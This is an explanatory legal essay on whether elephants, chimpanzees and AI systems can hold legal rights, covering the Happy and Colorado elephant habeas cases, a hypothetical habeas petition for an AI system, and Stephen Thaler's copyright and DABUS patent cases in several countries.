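DiFiore wrote that legal personhood is "often connected with the capacity" to take on duties as well as enjoy rights. She said animals can be held to legal obligations "neither individually nor collectively". A Connecticut court had made a similar argument in 2019 about three elephants, Beulah, Minnie and Karen. It reasoned that the state's constitution rests on a social compact, an agreement in which people accept duties in return for protection, and that elephants cannot join one.

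The obvious objection is that infants have rights but cannot bear duties. Fahey added that nobody would call a habeas petition for a parent with dementia improper. DiFiore tried to answer him with the word "collectively", meaning that a baby has rights because humans as a group can bear duties, even though the baby cannot.

Wilson found this unconvincing. If rights come from an agreement, he asked in effect, how can some members of a species sign it for others who never consented? He thought society gives children and disabled people rights simply because it wants to. He also drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 set out what it means to have a right against someone. If a landowner has a right that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to stay off, but the landowner need not owe anything in return. Likewise, a law against torturing dogs protects them by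 putting a duty on humans, although dogs owe nobody anything.

Wilson has the stronger argument. The law can sensibly command only those who can understand and keep a duty, but it can protect others too. Richard Cupp's version of the opposing argument is more careful because it allows for exceptions such as babies, but it explains why humans have rights without showing that nobody else could have one. Wilson's other examples, guard dogs and Happy's restraint in never trampling her keepers, are weaker because good behaviour is different from legal accountability.

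The ordinary definition of a legal person, as anyone able to hold rights or duties, adds to the confusion. *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* (Prall, 2025) blames it for some of the Project's defeats. Infants have no duties, and corporations lack many basic human rights, yet both are persons. Prall draws on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of separate legal "incidents", including standing to sue, liability for duties, and basic rights such as bodily integrity. A healthy adult has both active and passive incidents, while an infant is a passive person, with protections and standing but no duties.

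Prall argues that a court can give Happy a right without first deciding whether she is a person. On this view, basic rights should come first, and personhood would perhaps follow as an animal acquires more rights. A judge could recognise an elephant's interest in some degree of liberty without deciding whether elephants can own land or sign contracts. This view also helps explain why the judges in Happy's case seemed to be answering different questions. DiFiore reasoned that Happy had no right to liberty because she was not a person. Wilson wrote that the question was not whether Happy was a person, because "Happy is an elephant", and asked instead whether the law should give her the right.

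The bundle theory shows that a court could grant an elephant a single right, but not that the elephant deserves one. Kurki takes no position on whether it does. Prall makes the moral argument that sentient animals, those that can have good and bad experiences, are owed justice. A judge could accept all of Kurki's claims, reject Prall's argument, and rule for the zoo.

### Does the writ protect only humans?

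DiFiore relied more heavily on another ground. She held that the writ protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law", so an elephant's intelligence made no difference. Rivera called this "question begging in its purest form", because the court had to decide whether the law should recognise such a right for an elephant.

Much of Wilson's seventy-page dissent is a history of the writ. In 1772 abolitionists sought the writ for James Somerset, an enslaved man whose master had put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. Lord Mansfield, the English judge, freed him, but only on the ground that the master's written explanation for holding him was inadequate. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought into the state on her way from Virginia to Texas. Three years earlier, the US Supreme Court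 had held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens.

English judges also used the writ in family disputes. When Lady Rawlinson's husband had her kidnapped as she left church, he argued that the law gave him power over his wife, but the judges released her because the couple had signed a separation agreement. In 1774 Mansfield placed six-year-old Anne Bissell, the subject of a custody dispute, in a school where both parents could visit, even though the common law favoured the father. Rivera added the case of Standing Bear, a Native American leader who won his freedom in 1879 although the US government argued that Native Americans were not "persons" under the law.

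These cases are strong evidence against part of the majority's reasoning. They show that a captive did not always need an established right to liberty, and that a custodian could lose even when the law generally approved of that kind of custody. They do not show that the writ can extend to other species, because every captive in them was human, and the injustice in Somerset's case was that the law treated a man as property.

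DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people and abused wives "odious". Wilson also saw danger in it. He opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, and he criticised animal rights campaigns that had set pictures of lynching beside pictures of slaughter. He thought dropping the language of animal "personhood" would help avoid such comparisons. He argued only that judges had always used the writ flexibly, and that an elephant's suffering was a good enough reason to do so again.

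Both high courts also objected that the Project wanted to move the elephants from a zoo to a sanctuary, not set them free. DiFiore wrote that New York's writ generally requires a right to immediate release. The Project's lawyer told the Colorado Supreme Court that nobody was asking the zoo to let elephants loose in Colorado Springs. But courts have often used habeas to change custody. In 1724 English judges moved ten-year-old Frances Howland to her uncle's care, although she was "very unwilling" to go. Fahey and Rivera both cited a 1986 New York decision that allowed the writ for a transfer to a different kind of institution. The objection is therefore weak on its own, but it is stronger as a sign of how little habeas can offer an animal that cannot safely live free.

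### A flood of petitions

The New York majority warned that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". DiFiore said it would threaten farming, medical research, service animals and pets, among other things. She also asked which species would qualify, who could file for them, and how a judge would tell an unjust confinement from an ordinary one. She noted that pigs and chickens often live in far tighter confinement than the Bronx Zoo's elephants.

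Wilson replied that a hearing for one elephant was about the smallest step a court could take. It would not guarantee Happy a transfer, and it would not help elephants that live with companions in a large safari park. Somerset's victory had not led to a rush of petitions, although thousands of people were enslaved in England at the time, and Wilson asked whether anyone would now disapprove if it had. He also argued that judges often limit broad principles. For example, in 2021 the same court let a grandmother sue for emotional distress over her grandchild's death without extending that right to everyone who hears of an accident.

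Wilson was less persuasive about which animals should qualify. He and Rivera both excluded domestic animals because centuries of breeding had adapted them to living with humans. This would keep pet owners out of court. But breeding a pig for a farm does not show that the pig does well in a crate, and if suffering and intelligence are what count, DiFiore's question about pigs deserves a better answer than the dissenters gave.

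Some supporters of animal rights accept that legal protection would not stop at chimpanzees and elephants. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, recommends "diving down the slippery slope headfirst". He argues that the usual reasons for giving chimpanzees legal protection, combined with ordinary caution about uncertain risks, also apply to insects and some future AI systems. He cites an estimate that there are about 120 million living insects for every human. He admits that the law may never manage to give all of them full and equal status, and says his argument has few, if any, immediate practical consequences. His argument supports DiFiore's concern about where the principle might lead, but he thinks the law should change gradually rather than not at all.

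### Leaving it to the legislature

All of these courts told the Project to take its case to legislators. DiFiore made this argument too, but acknowledged that in New York the courts, not the legislature, decide how far the common-law writ extends. Rivera answered, "The common law is our bailiwick." Wilson gave examples of the court changing old rules without waiting for a statute. In 1881 it abandoned the rule that taking a dog was not theft, and in 1916 it made a car manufacturer liable to a driver who had bought the car from someone else. He also recalled that in the 1840s New York's legislators repeatedly refused to reform married women's property rights, so a court that waits for legislators to act may wait a long time.

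The majority's best evidence was existing legislation. New York punishes animal cruelty, enforces trusts for pets and lets a divorce court consider a companion animal's interests. It has also banned elephants from entertainment acts, with an exception for accredited zoos. Legislators had evidently considered elephants in zoos and chosen to allow them, which is a reasonable ground for a judge to hesitate.

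Deference to the legislature was easier to defend in Colorado, whose supreme court treats habeas as a right defined by statute. The statute lets "any person" seek release. Colorado's general definition of "person" covers individuals, corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity". The court relied on that definition and on dictionaries to conclude that the legislature meant human beings. That conclusion is odd because the list includes corporations, but nothing on the list suggests that it covers elephants. The justices also applied Fletcher's clear-statement rule from the whales' case. They added that the Project would have lost under the common law too, since its position rested mainly on Fahey's concurrence and the two dissents in Happy's case.

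### Courts that ruled the other way

In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted a habeas petition for Cecilia, a zoo chimpanzee, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The judge drew on a clause of Argentina's constitution that protects the environment, and so could present Cecilia's welfare as part of what the constitution already protected.

Ecuador's judges had an even stronger legal basis, because the country's constitution grants rights to nature. In 2022 its Constitutional Court held that those rights cover animals, Reason reported. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey whom officials had taken from a private home. She had died in a zoo before the ruling, so the decision did not free any animal. Without a constitutional right of nature, the Project's petitions in New York and Colorado relied only on the writ and the claim that elephants and chimpanzees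 are autonomous.

Courts elsewhere have been less consistent than campaigners sometimes suggest. Wilson cited a 2017 decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear named Chucho. But in 2020 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that Chucho had no fundamental rights and could not use the writ. The same year, a high court in Pakistan ordered an elephant moved from a zoo to a sanctuary, reasoning that animals have natural rights of their own.

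### An AI system that keeps its promises

Suppose someone asks a New York judge for habeas corpus on behalf of an AI system because the company that runs it will not let it operate anywhere else. The system can hold a conversation, negotiate a contract and then do what it agreed to do.

The argument from duties would be much harder to use against this system than against Tommy. Nobody can explain an obligation to a chimpanzee and expect it to comply, but the AI system could read the contract, describe what it had promised and deliver the work on time. The company's lawyers could still object that the system cannot be "held legally accountable", which DiFiore also asked about animals. A system with no money cannot pay damages, and the law would currently hold its operator or user to the contract. But legislators could let it own assets, as they let corporations, so this is a gap in the law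 more than a limit on what the system can do. Even proving that the system can bear duties might not win the case, because the 2014 court treated that ability as necessary for legal rights and never said that it was enough.

The rule that the writ protects only humans would also exclude an AI system. The Colorado ruling concerns nonhuman animals, so it does not decide a case about software, but a court that reads "person" as "human being" would easily reach the same result. Christopher Berry, executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project, told Reason that the Colorado opinion would look worse and worse as people discover or engineer new kinds of intelligence.

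DiFiore's answer about corporations would be an even bigger problem for AI systems. She wrote that corporations have no liberty for habeas to protect because nobody can hold them in custody. An AI system has no body to bring before a judge. Its owner could copy it to another data centre while the original kept running, so it is unclear which copy a judge would be releasing, or from what. The objection to transfers would also apply, since the system would only move from one owner's computers to another's.

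Judges would also worry more about endless petitions on behalf of AI systems, because an operator can start a thousand copies of a program in an afternoon. The argument for deferring to legislators would be somewhat weaker, because New York has a detailed code of animal welfare that a ruling could displace but no such code for AI. Still, a judge would probably want a clear instruction from the legislature before interfering with a company's control of its own software, and some states already have statutes that deny AI legal personhood.

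To persuade either dissenting judge in Happy's case, lawyers for an AI system would need good evidence that it can suffer, and a record of keeping contracts would not be such evidence. Quartz suggested that the dissents could apply to AI because they rest on autonomy and not on biology. Rivera did write that the writ should be open to "any other autonomous being, regardless of species", but she also tied the right to "the sanctity of the body" and described Happy as a creature who feels. Wilson relied on Happy's suffering, and on the fact that elephants are wild animals not bred for captivity. An AI system that a company builds to serve people from inside a data centre is more like the domestic dog in Wilson's dissent than the elephant.

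## Why did US courts hold that a machine cannot be an author?

American courts held that a machine cannot be an author because the Copyright Act of 1976, read as a whole, uses that word for human beings. The wording of a statute also decided the Colorado elephants' case. Stephen Thaler wanted the copyright in a picture, and he needed the Creativity Machine to count as the picture's author because the Act initially gives every copyright to the author.

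### The application and the refusals

Thaler applied to register the picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", on 3 November 2018, according to the Copyright Office decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. The appeals court later gave the date as May 2019. He named the Creativity Machine as author and himself as claimant, and said the copyright had passed to him through "ownership of the machine". He added in a note that an algorithm had created the picture autonomously and that he was registering it as a work made for hire, the category that lets an employer own what an employee creates.

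A US copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work and records it in a lasting form. Registration confirms the copyright, and the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing over copying. If the Copyright Office rightly refuses to register a work because it has no author, the work never had a copyright, and anyone may copy it.

The Office refused to register the picture in August 2019 because no human had created it. Thaler asked it to reconsider, agreeing that the work lacked "traditional human authorship" but arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute or the case law. The Office refused again in March 2020. In February 2022 its Review Board, the last stage inside the agency, told Thaler that he had to show that a human had made the work or give the Office a reason to abandon a century of case law, and that he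 had "done neither". The Board acknowledged that it knew of no American court that had considered whether AI could be an author.

Thaler then sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the same law the whales' attorney had relied on. In such a case, the judge reviews the record the agency had. Thaler now said that he had instructed and directed the machine, but Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia would not accept facts that contradicted his application, so no court decided whether he was the author himself. In August 2023, she ruled for the Copyright Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

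### Photographs, spirits and a garden

The Act protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and Thaler argued that judges had always adapted copyright to new technology. Howell agreed, but found that every extension, including the one to photographs, had still involved a human creator. Copyright therefore could not cover this picture.

She relied mainly on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company that copied the photograph argued that a camera only reproduces what stands in front of it. The Court upheld the copyright because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light, so the picture expressed his own "mental conception".

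Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, drew the opposite lesson from photography. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the request for Supreme Court review, he argued that judges have protected photographs that owe a great deal to luck, including one that an amateur took of an arrest. If Thaler took photographs at random all day, Abbott wrote, he would be the author of every one. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), answered in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* that nobody in those cases had named the camera as the author. That is a good answer to Thaler's application, but it would be less useful against someone who claimed to be the author of a picture he had asked an AI system to make.

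Howell also cited cases about books that people attributed to spirits. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, a 1997 Ninth Circuit case, believers held that celestial beings had supplied the words. The court upheld the copyright, but only because humans had chosen the questions and selected and arranged the answers. In 2000, a New York judge reached a similar result for a woman who had filled nearly thirty notebooks with the words of a "Voice", because she and two colleagues had revised and edited them. In 1941, a California judge found no infringement because the defendant had copied only the spirit's messages and not the plaintiff's arrangement of them. These cases support Howell fairly well, because each court protected only what a human had added.

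In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, applied the requirement to a person's work and refused copyright in a planted garden. It said that authors "must be human" and that the garden owed its form to nature, even though a person had planned the original planting. Howell also cited the macaque's case, although that case was decided on the question of who may sue.

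Her historical argument was weaker. She noted that the previous copyright law, from 1909, let only a "person" secure a copyright, and concluded that it covered only human creators. But "person" in American statutes often includes companies, and the 1909 law itself treated employers as authors.

### The seven clues

Thaler appealed and lost again on 18 March 2025, in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett's opinion relied much less on earlier cases than Howell's had. The Act does not define "author", so Millett listed seven provisions that make sense only if an author is human.

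Millett started with ownership. A copyright "vests initially in the author", meaning the author owns it as soon as the work exists. A machine cannot own property, so Millett reasoned that it cannot be an author. This provision was a direct obstacle for Thaler, who wanted the machine to be the author and the copyright to go straight to him.

A copyright also normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have "lives". Thaler disagreed, telling Rosen (2025) in *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations, as "Automatoners" Prevail Again* that machines degrade as living beings do and that his own retired computers had typically declined within five to ten years. But if a computer's working life counted, an owner could lengthen a copyright by continuing to repair an old computer.

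Millett then cited the family provisions that Judge Bea had used against Naruto, reasoning that a machine has no widow or children. Abbott thinks these provisions show only that most authors have been human and that Congress wrote them for the usual case.

The Act also requires the owner to sign a document that transfers a copyright. Millett wrote that machines have no signatures and no legal capacity to give one. Thaler replied that DABUS has a "neural fingerprint" that someone could record and keep. A fingerprint might identify the machine, but a signature also shows that the signer agreed to something. Still, the provision is weak evidence about who can be an author, because it concerns the owner, who on Thaler's theory would have been Thaler.

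The nationality provision is probably the weakest of the seven. The Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's "nationality or domicile" (a person's permanent home), and Millett observed that machines have neither. But the provision makes both irrelevant, so it is odd to infer from it that an author must have them.

The definition of a joint work also suggests that authors must be human, because it requires two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions. Millett wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything", but cited no evidence. Thaler insisted that DABUS has intentions. Judges may find Millett's statement harder to defend as software gets better at planning, but the definition applies only to works with several authors, and Thaler had named one.

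The last clue is that the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. It describes a computer program as a set of instructions that someone uses to "bring about a certain result", and a machine as having an owner who can maintain and repair it. This is better evidence than the clues about families and homes, because many humans lack those too. If "author" included machines, the Act would use "machine" both for the author and for the author's equipment.

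### The example of married women

Millett conceded that none of these provisions sets a requirement for every author. An author may have no children, no domicile and no conventional signature. Even the ability to own property has not always been required. In the nineteenth century, under the rules known as coverture, married women could not own property, including copyrights, yet their books still qualified for protection. Millett cited an 1892 Supreme Court decision that recognised one such woman, Mrs Terhune, as the author of her book.

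This concession weakens the argument from ownership. Mrs Terhune was legally an author, although the law did not let her own what she had written. Thaler wanted a similar separation, with the machine as author and himself as owner. Millett answered that the current Act, "taken as a whole", requires authors to be human, because humans as a group have all the attributes it expects of authors and machines have none.

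An argument like this can hold even if one or two clues are weak, but part of it depends on other areas of law. If a state let AI systems own property and sign contracts, the clues about ownership and signatures would be much weaker. The holding would still bind federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., because the court held that an author must be human, not merely able to own things.

### Companies as authors

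Thaler's best textual argument was that the Copyright Act already allows authors who are not human. When an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer "is considered the author", so companies and governments can be authors.

Millett thought the word "considered" was critical. In her reading, a human employee creates the work, and the law instantly transfers the rights and the status of author to the employer. If Congress had wanted companies to be authors in the ordinary sense, she wrote, it would have said that employers "are the author".

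Matt Blaszczyk, a copyright scholar who agreed with the outcome, found this reading laboured. In Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he noted that American law treats the employer as the author from the start, not as someone who receives the rights afterwards. Abbott found further counter-evidence in the Act's definitions. One, cited in Abbott's (2026) *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, refers to works whose authors are "legal entities with headquarters in the United States". Another defines an anonymous work as one for which "no natural person is identified as author".

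Abbott's first definition undermines Millett's claim that Congress never used the word "author" by itself for anything nonhuman. But it does not help a machine, which is neither a human being nor a legal entity with a headquarters. A company becomes an author only because someone worked for it or accepted a commission from it. Abbott's second definition proves less, since a work can have a human author whom nobody has identified.

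Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee, so that he should be "considered the author" of its picture. Abbott said that Thaler had complete control over the machine, an important sign of employment in copyright law. He added that "employee" can mean different things in different statutes, so a ruling for Thaler would have no wider effect. The Review Board answered that the machine could not make a contract of employment. Howell noted that the Act speaks of an employee's work within "his or her employment". Millett gave the more basic answer that the Act protects only "works of authorship", even when the work is made for hire, so a human must have created the work before the employer can be considered its author.

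As a fallback, Abbott relied on accession, the old property rule that gives the owner of a cow her calf. He cited a sixth-century Irish king who supposedly applied it to copying: "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". The government's lawyers replied that owning a picture is different from owning the copyright in it. Howell had already dismissed all such theories for putting "the cart before the horse", because they could only determine who owned an existing copyright, not create one.

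### The "inert instrument"

Millett argued that the meaning of "author" was already settled when Congress passed the Act in 1976. Ten years earlier, the head of the Copyright Office had told Congress that computers raised difficult questions, and that the crucial one was whether a work "is basically one of human authorship". In 1973 the Office's manual required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent". Courts often presume that a term with a well-settled meaning keeps that meaning when Congress reuses it.

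Blaszczyk noted that the Office had formally adopted its rule only three years before the Act, so "well-settled" somewhat overstates how established it was. Abbott quoted a 1989 Supreme Court decision on "employee", another word the Act does not define, in which the justices refused to read much into Congress's silence.

Millett also cited a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. In its final report, the commission found "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes authorship. It wrote that the computer, "like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument", which does only what a human directs it to do.

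The commission published this report in 1978, two years after Congress passed the Act. Millett acknowledged this gap but thought the report showed what people already believed in 1976. Summaries of the commission's earlier meetings, published by the Library of Congress before the Act passed, contain no suggestion from any member that a computer could be an author. In 1980, Congress amended the Act's rules on computer programs but did not change its provisions on authorship.

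The report is plainly out of date as a description of the Creativity Machine. The Office had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the machine made the picture autonomously, and nobody directs how a modern image generator forms each line. Millett used the report as evidence of what "author" meant in the 1970s, which does not require it to describe modern computers correctly. But the commission based its conclusion on the fact that the computers of its time were inert, and it might have reached a different conclusion about a machine that was not.

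The 1966 report is better evidence for Millett's conclusion. It distinguished a hypothetical work whose creative elements were "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine" from one in which the computer merely assisted. So the Office had at least considered machines that could create works before Congress reused the word "author".

### The Supreme Court declines the case

The appeals court refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and in October Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take it. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in late November, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Such a request usually means that at least one justice wants to look at a case more closely.

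Abbott asked the Supreme Court whether copyright covers AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a human. The government posed a narrower question: whether the Copyright Office could refuse an image for which nobody had identified a human author. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this a strategic reframing that tied the case to its unusual facts and left open the harder questions about human and AI collaboration. The government also argued that no other appeals court disagreed with the D.C. Circuit. Abbott replied that none could have disagreed, since this was the first published refusal of its kind.

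On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court denied Thaler's petition "without comment" (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The denial ended his case but was not a ruling on the merits. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), the Court has not addressed the question.

### What the courts left open

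Millett did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued that this word, too, means humans. If the Office is right, Congress could not give copyright to a work with no human author under that clause, even by amending the Act. Millett said the Act was enough to decide the case and that judges should go no further than necessary.

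Millett also put off the question of machines that respond to incentives. American copyright exists to encourage people to create and publish works for the public's benefit. Howell had written that "non-human actors" need no such encouragement, and Millett agreed that machines, including Thaler's, do not respond to money. This only partly answered Thaler, who was worried about the people who build and use such machines. Millett replied that those people could still seek copyright in works they make with AI help.

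She then considered a future machine that might respond to incentives, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and quoted his poem about his cat. She wrote that "there will be time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with such machines. But if the Act requires a human author, as she held, only Congress can change the requirement, and the Office can only advise it. In January 2025 the Office had recommended leaving the law on AI-generated works as it was.

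### Does the rule matter in practice?

Blaszczyk expects the ruling to have a "thin" practical effect. Millett herself wrote that the human authorship requirement does not impede the protection of works made with AI, because the author can be the person who created, operated or used the system. In a later article, Blaszczyk argues that the threshold is so low that the law is "only nominally faithful" to the idea of a human author. Government figures give him some support, since they show that the Office registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025.

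Thaler's side replied that the rule does harm. Abbott wrote that the Copyright Office makes applicants disclaim the AI-generated parts of a work and has refused to register images whose makers wrote hundreds of prompts. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that a group of professors, including Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig, told the Supreme Court that leaving AI-generated works unprotected threatens American creativity and economic growth. Mondaq's *Dr. Thaler Is Right, in Part* argues that the law should keep the human authorship requirement but accept that people who create through AI can often meet it.

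Most of these complaints are about how much a person must contribute, a question Millett expressly left aside. Her holding directly affects only works that no person claims to have authored, and few applicants will name a machine as the author, as Thaler did. Thaler told Rosen that machines would produce an explosion of new ideas, "many of which humans will claim as their own". A rule that turns away applicants who credit a machine gives other people a reason not to credit one.

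The rule will matter more if AI systems produce valuable works that no person had any creative part in, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading, anyone in the United States may copy those works. British law instead treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, so someone in Thaler's position might get the copyright there without arguing that the machine was an author.

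## Why did most patent systems refuse a machine inventor, and where did they differ?

Most patent systems refused because a patent belongs first to the inventor, and a machine can neither own a patent nor transfer one. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but five appeal judges overturned his decision within nine months. Patent systems still differ on whether a person who runs a machine and takes up its result can name himself as the inventor. German and Swiss courts have let Thaler do so, while the British courts and the European Patent Office have not.

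### The two inventions and the missing name

The container in Thaler's first application has a wall with a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges that repeats at smaller scales. Each pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. According to the abstract in The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, such containers can lock together, are easier to grip, and transfer heat better. The second application covers an emergency light that flickers about four times a second, in a broken rhythm meant to attract people's attention and be detected by software that looks for anomalies.

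The project filed first in Britain because the patent office there can examine an invention before it considers the inventor's name. Thaler named DABUS only after both inventions had, by the project's account, passed a preliminary check that they were new, inventive and useful. The project says it wanted to be candid, and notes that misstating who invented something can be a crime in the United States and Canada. It eventually took the combined application to eighteen patent systems.

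Patent offices ask for the inventor's name because the right to the patent starts with that person. An employer, a buyer or an heir may apply instead, but must say how they got the right from the inventor. Companies own most patents, so it was not unusual for Thaler to want a patent on something he said he had not invented. But he named no person from whom the right could have come to him. Publishing the inventor's name also lets someone who believes she is the true inventor object, and it can help employees claim credit or compensation.

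### "Individual" in American patent law

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, ruled against Thaler. Judge Stark wrote that the court did not have to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, because Congress had defined "inventor." Since 2011 the Patent Act has described an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court had held in 2012 that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless there is some sign that Congress intended otherwise.

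Stark found no sign in the Patent Act that Congress meant "individual" to include machines. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". He also cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit ruling that "individual" does not cover animals, so an earlier loss for animals contributed to the ruling against a machine inventor.

On the American forms, Thaler wrote in place of the inventor's surname that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. Inventors must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor, so he submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He included a document that supposedly transferred the machine's rights to him. Stark did not decide whether software can hold beliefs, but he noted that nothing in the record showed it could, and that Thaler had needed to make the statement himself.

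Thaler's lawyers pointed out that another section lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that "whoever" normally includes companies. Stark replied that the same section makes the patent subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. The lawyers also relied on a rule that "the manner in which the invention was made" does not count against a patent. Stark read this rule to mean that routine experiments can lead to a patentable invention, just as a flash of genius can. That seems right, since the rule concerns what deserves a patent rather than who may receive one.

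The court had already held that companies and governments cannot be inventors. Stark's ruling also has firmer support in the statutory text than Judge Millett's in the Creativity Machine case, because he had a statutory definition and she did not. But later courts can learn less about machines from his ruling, because he never had to say what a machine lacks. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2023.

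### The British list and Birss's dissent

Thaler had more room to argue in Britain, because the Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention and does not explicitly say that a deviser must be human.

Kitchin relied on section 7 of the Act, which lists everyone who may receive a patent. The patent goes to the inventor, unless a rule of law or an earlier agreement already entitled someone else, such as an employer, to the invention when the inventor made it. The successors of either may also receive the patent, and the list ends "and to no other person". Kitchin concluded that everyone else on the list has to claim through the inventor, who must therefore be a person. Lord Hoffmann had described the inventor in 2007 as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept.

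Every British judge who considered the question agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss, in the Court of Appeal, would still have let the applications go ahead. Birss thought that Thaler had honestly stated his belief about the inventor and the source of his own right to the patent, and that it was not the patent office's role to reject an application because the applicant's belief was wrong in law. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning before the Supreme Court.

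Kitchin accepted that the office cannot investigate every claim, and that Parliament set the bar low so that an honest mistake about the inventor's identity would not cost an applicant the patent. But Thaler was not mistaken about how the container had come about, and he named something that could not be an inventor in law. Kitchin compared this with a 1987 case in which a piston-ring maker, which was obviously not the inventor, failed to say which route in section 7 gave it the right to apply. The office could refuse a statement that was defective on its face.

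Birss's approach respects the limited role of a patent office, but it depends on somebody else correcting the error later. Ordinarily, a rival who claims to be the true inventor would do that. Nobody could claim to have invented the container, so a patent based on a legally impossible statement might have stood unchallenged.

### Australia's change of mind

Thaler got his best result from a judge in Australia, where the Patents Act does not define "inventor". Justice Beach of the Federal Court ruled for him on 30 July 2021 in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). Gilbert + Tobin's *All systems no* sets out his reasons: "inventor" is an agent noun, and an agent can be a person or a thing; many otherwise patentable inventions have no human inventor; and nothing in the Act ruled out a machine. Clayton Utz's *Robots are taking over the patent world* explains that Beach accepted that only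 a person can receive a patent, but saw no reason why a machine could not be named as the inventor. Thaler would hold the patent because he derived his title from DABUS.

The Commissioner of Patents appealed, and in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (April 2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed the decision. They tied the right to a patent to an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons", according to National Law Review's *Australia Re-Aligned with Major Jurisdictions for AI-Based Inventorship*. According to Mondaq's *Australian Federal Court says AI machines cannot be inventors*, they also held that nobody can be entitled to a patent unless such an inventor can be identified. In November 2022 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

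Beach was right about the English language, but the difficulty was section 15 of the Act. It grants patents to the inventor, to someone who could demand that the patent be assigned to them, or to someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor". The Deputy Commissioner who first refused the application had pointed out that a machine cannot assign property. On Beach's reading, Thaler derived title from a machine that had never held it.

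### The European gap

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a treaty. Its Legal Board of Appeal ruled on the container application in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) and on the light application in a parallel decision the same day. Thaler had first told the office that he acquired the right to the patent as DABUS's employer. Nine days later he changed this to "successor in title", meaning someone who takes over another's right. His own supporting document stated that machines "cannot own property", which undercut both claims.

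The board held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. It relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor" and on the Convention's rule that the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor, which presupposes an inventor who can hold a right.

As a fallback, Thaler asked to name no inventor, and the board partly agreed with him. Applicants must name the inventor mainly to protect the inventor's own rights, and the board thought this duty arguably lapses when no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must also state that his right comes from employing the inventor or succeeding to the inventor's title, and owning and creating the machine did not count as either.

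The board also accepted that an invention made by AI is arguably patentable, because under European law it does not matter how an invention was made. It acknowledged that its conclusions leave a gap, since an invention may qualify for a patent to which nobody has a right, and left the gap to legislators. It doubted that this caused much trouble in practice, because it knew of no case law that prevented the owner or user of a machine from naming himself as inventor. Thaler later tried that in another application, and a board rejected it in February 2026 (T 0528/25).

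### Does the owner of the tree own the invention?

All these rulings left Thaler with one argument that did not require DABUS to hold any rights, the accession rule he also used in his copyright case. He claimed to own what DABUS produced, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. In Britain he could base this argument on the wording of section 7, because accession is a "rule of law" that might entitle someone to an invention from the moment it is made.

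Kitchin rejected Thaler's accession argument on two grounds. He had already decided that "invention" in the Act means something devised by a person, so there was no invention for Thaler to own. He also held that accession concerns new tangible property produced by existing tangible property. The container application described a concept, and Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to concepts.

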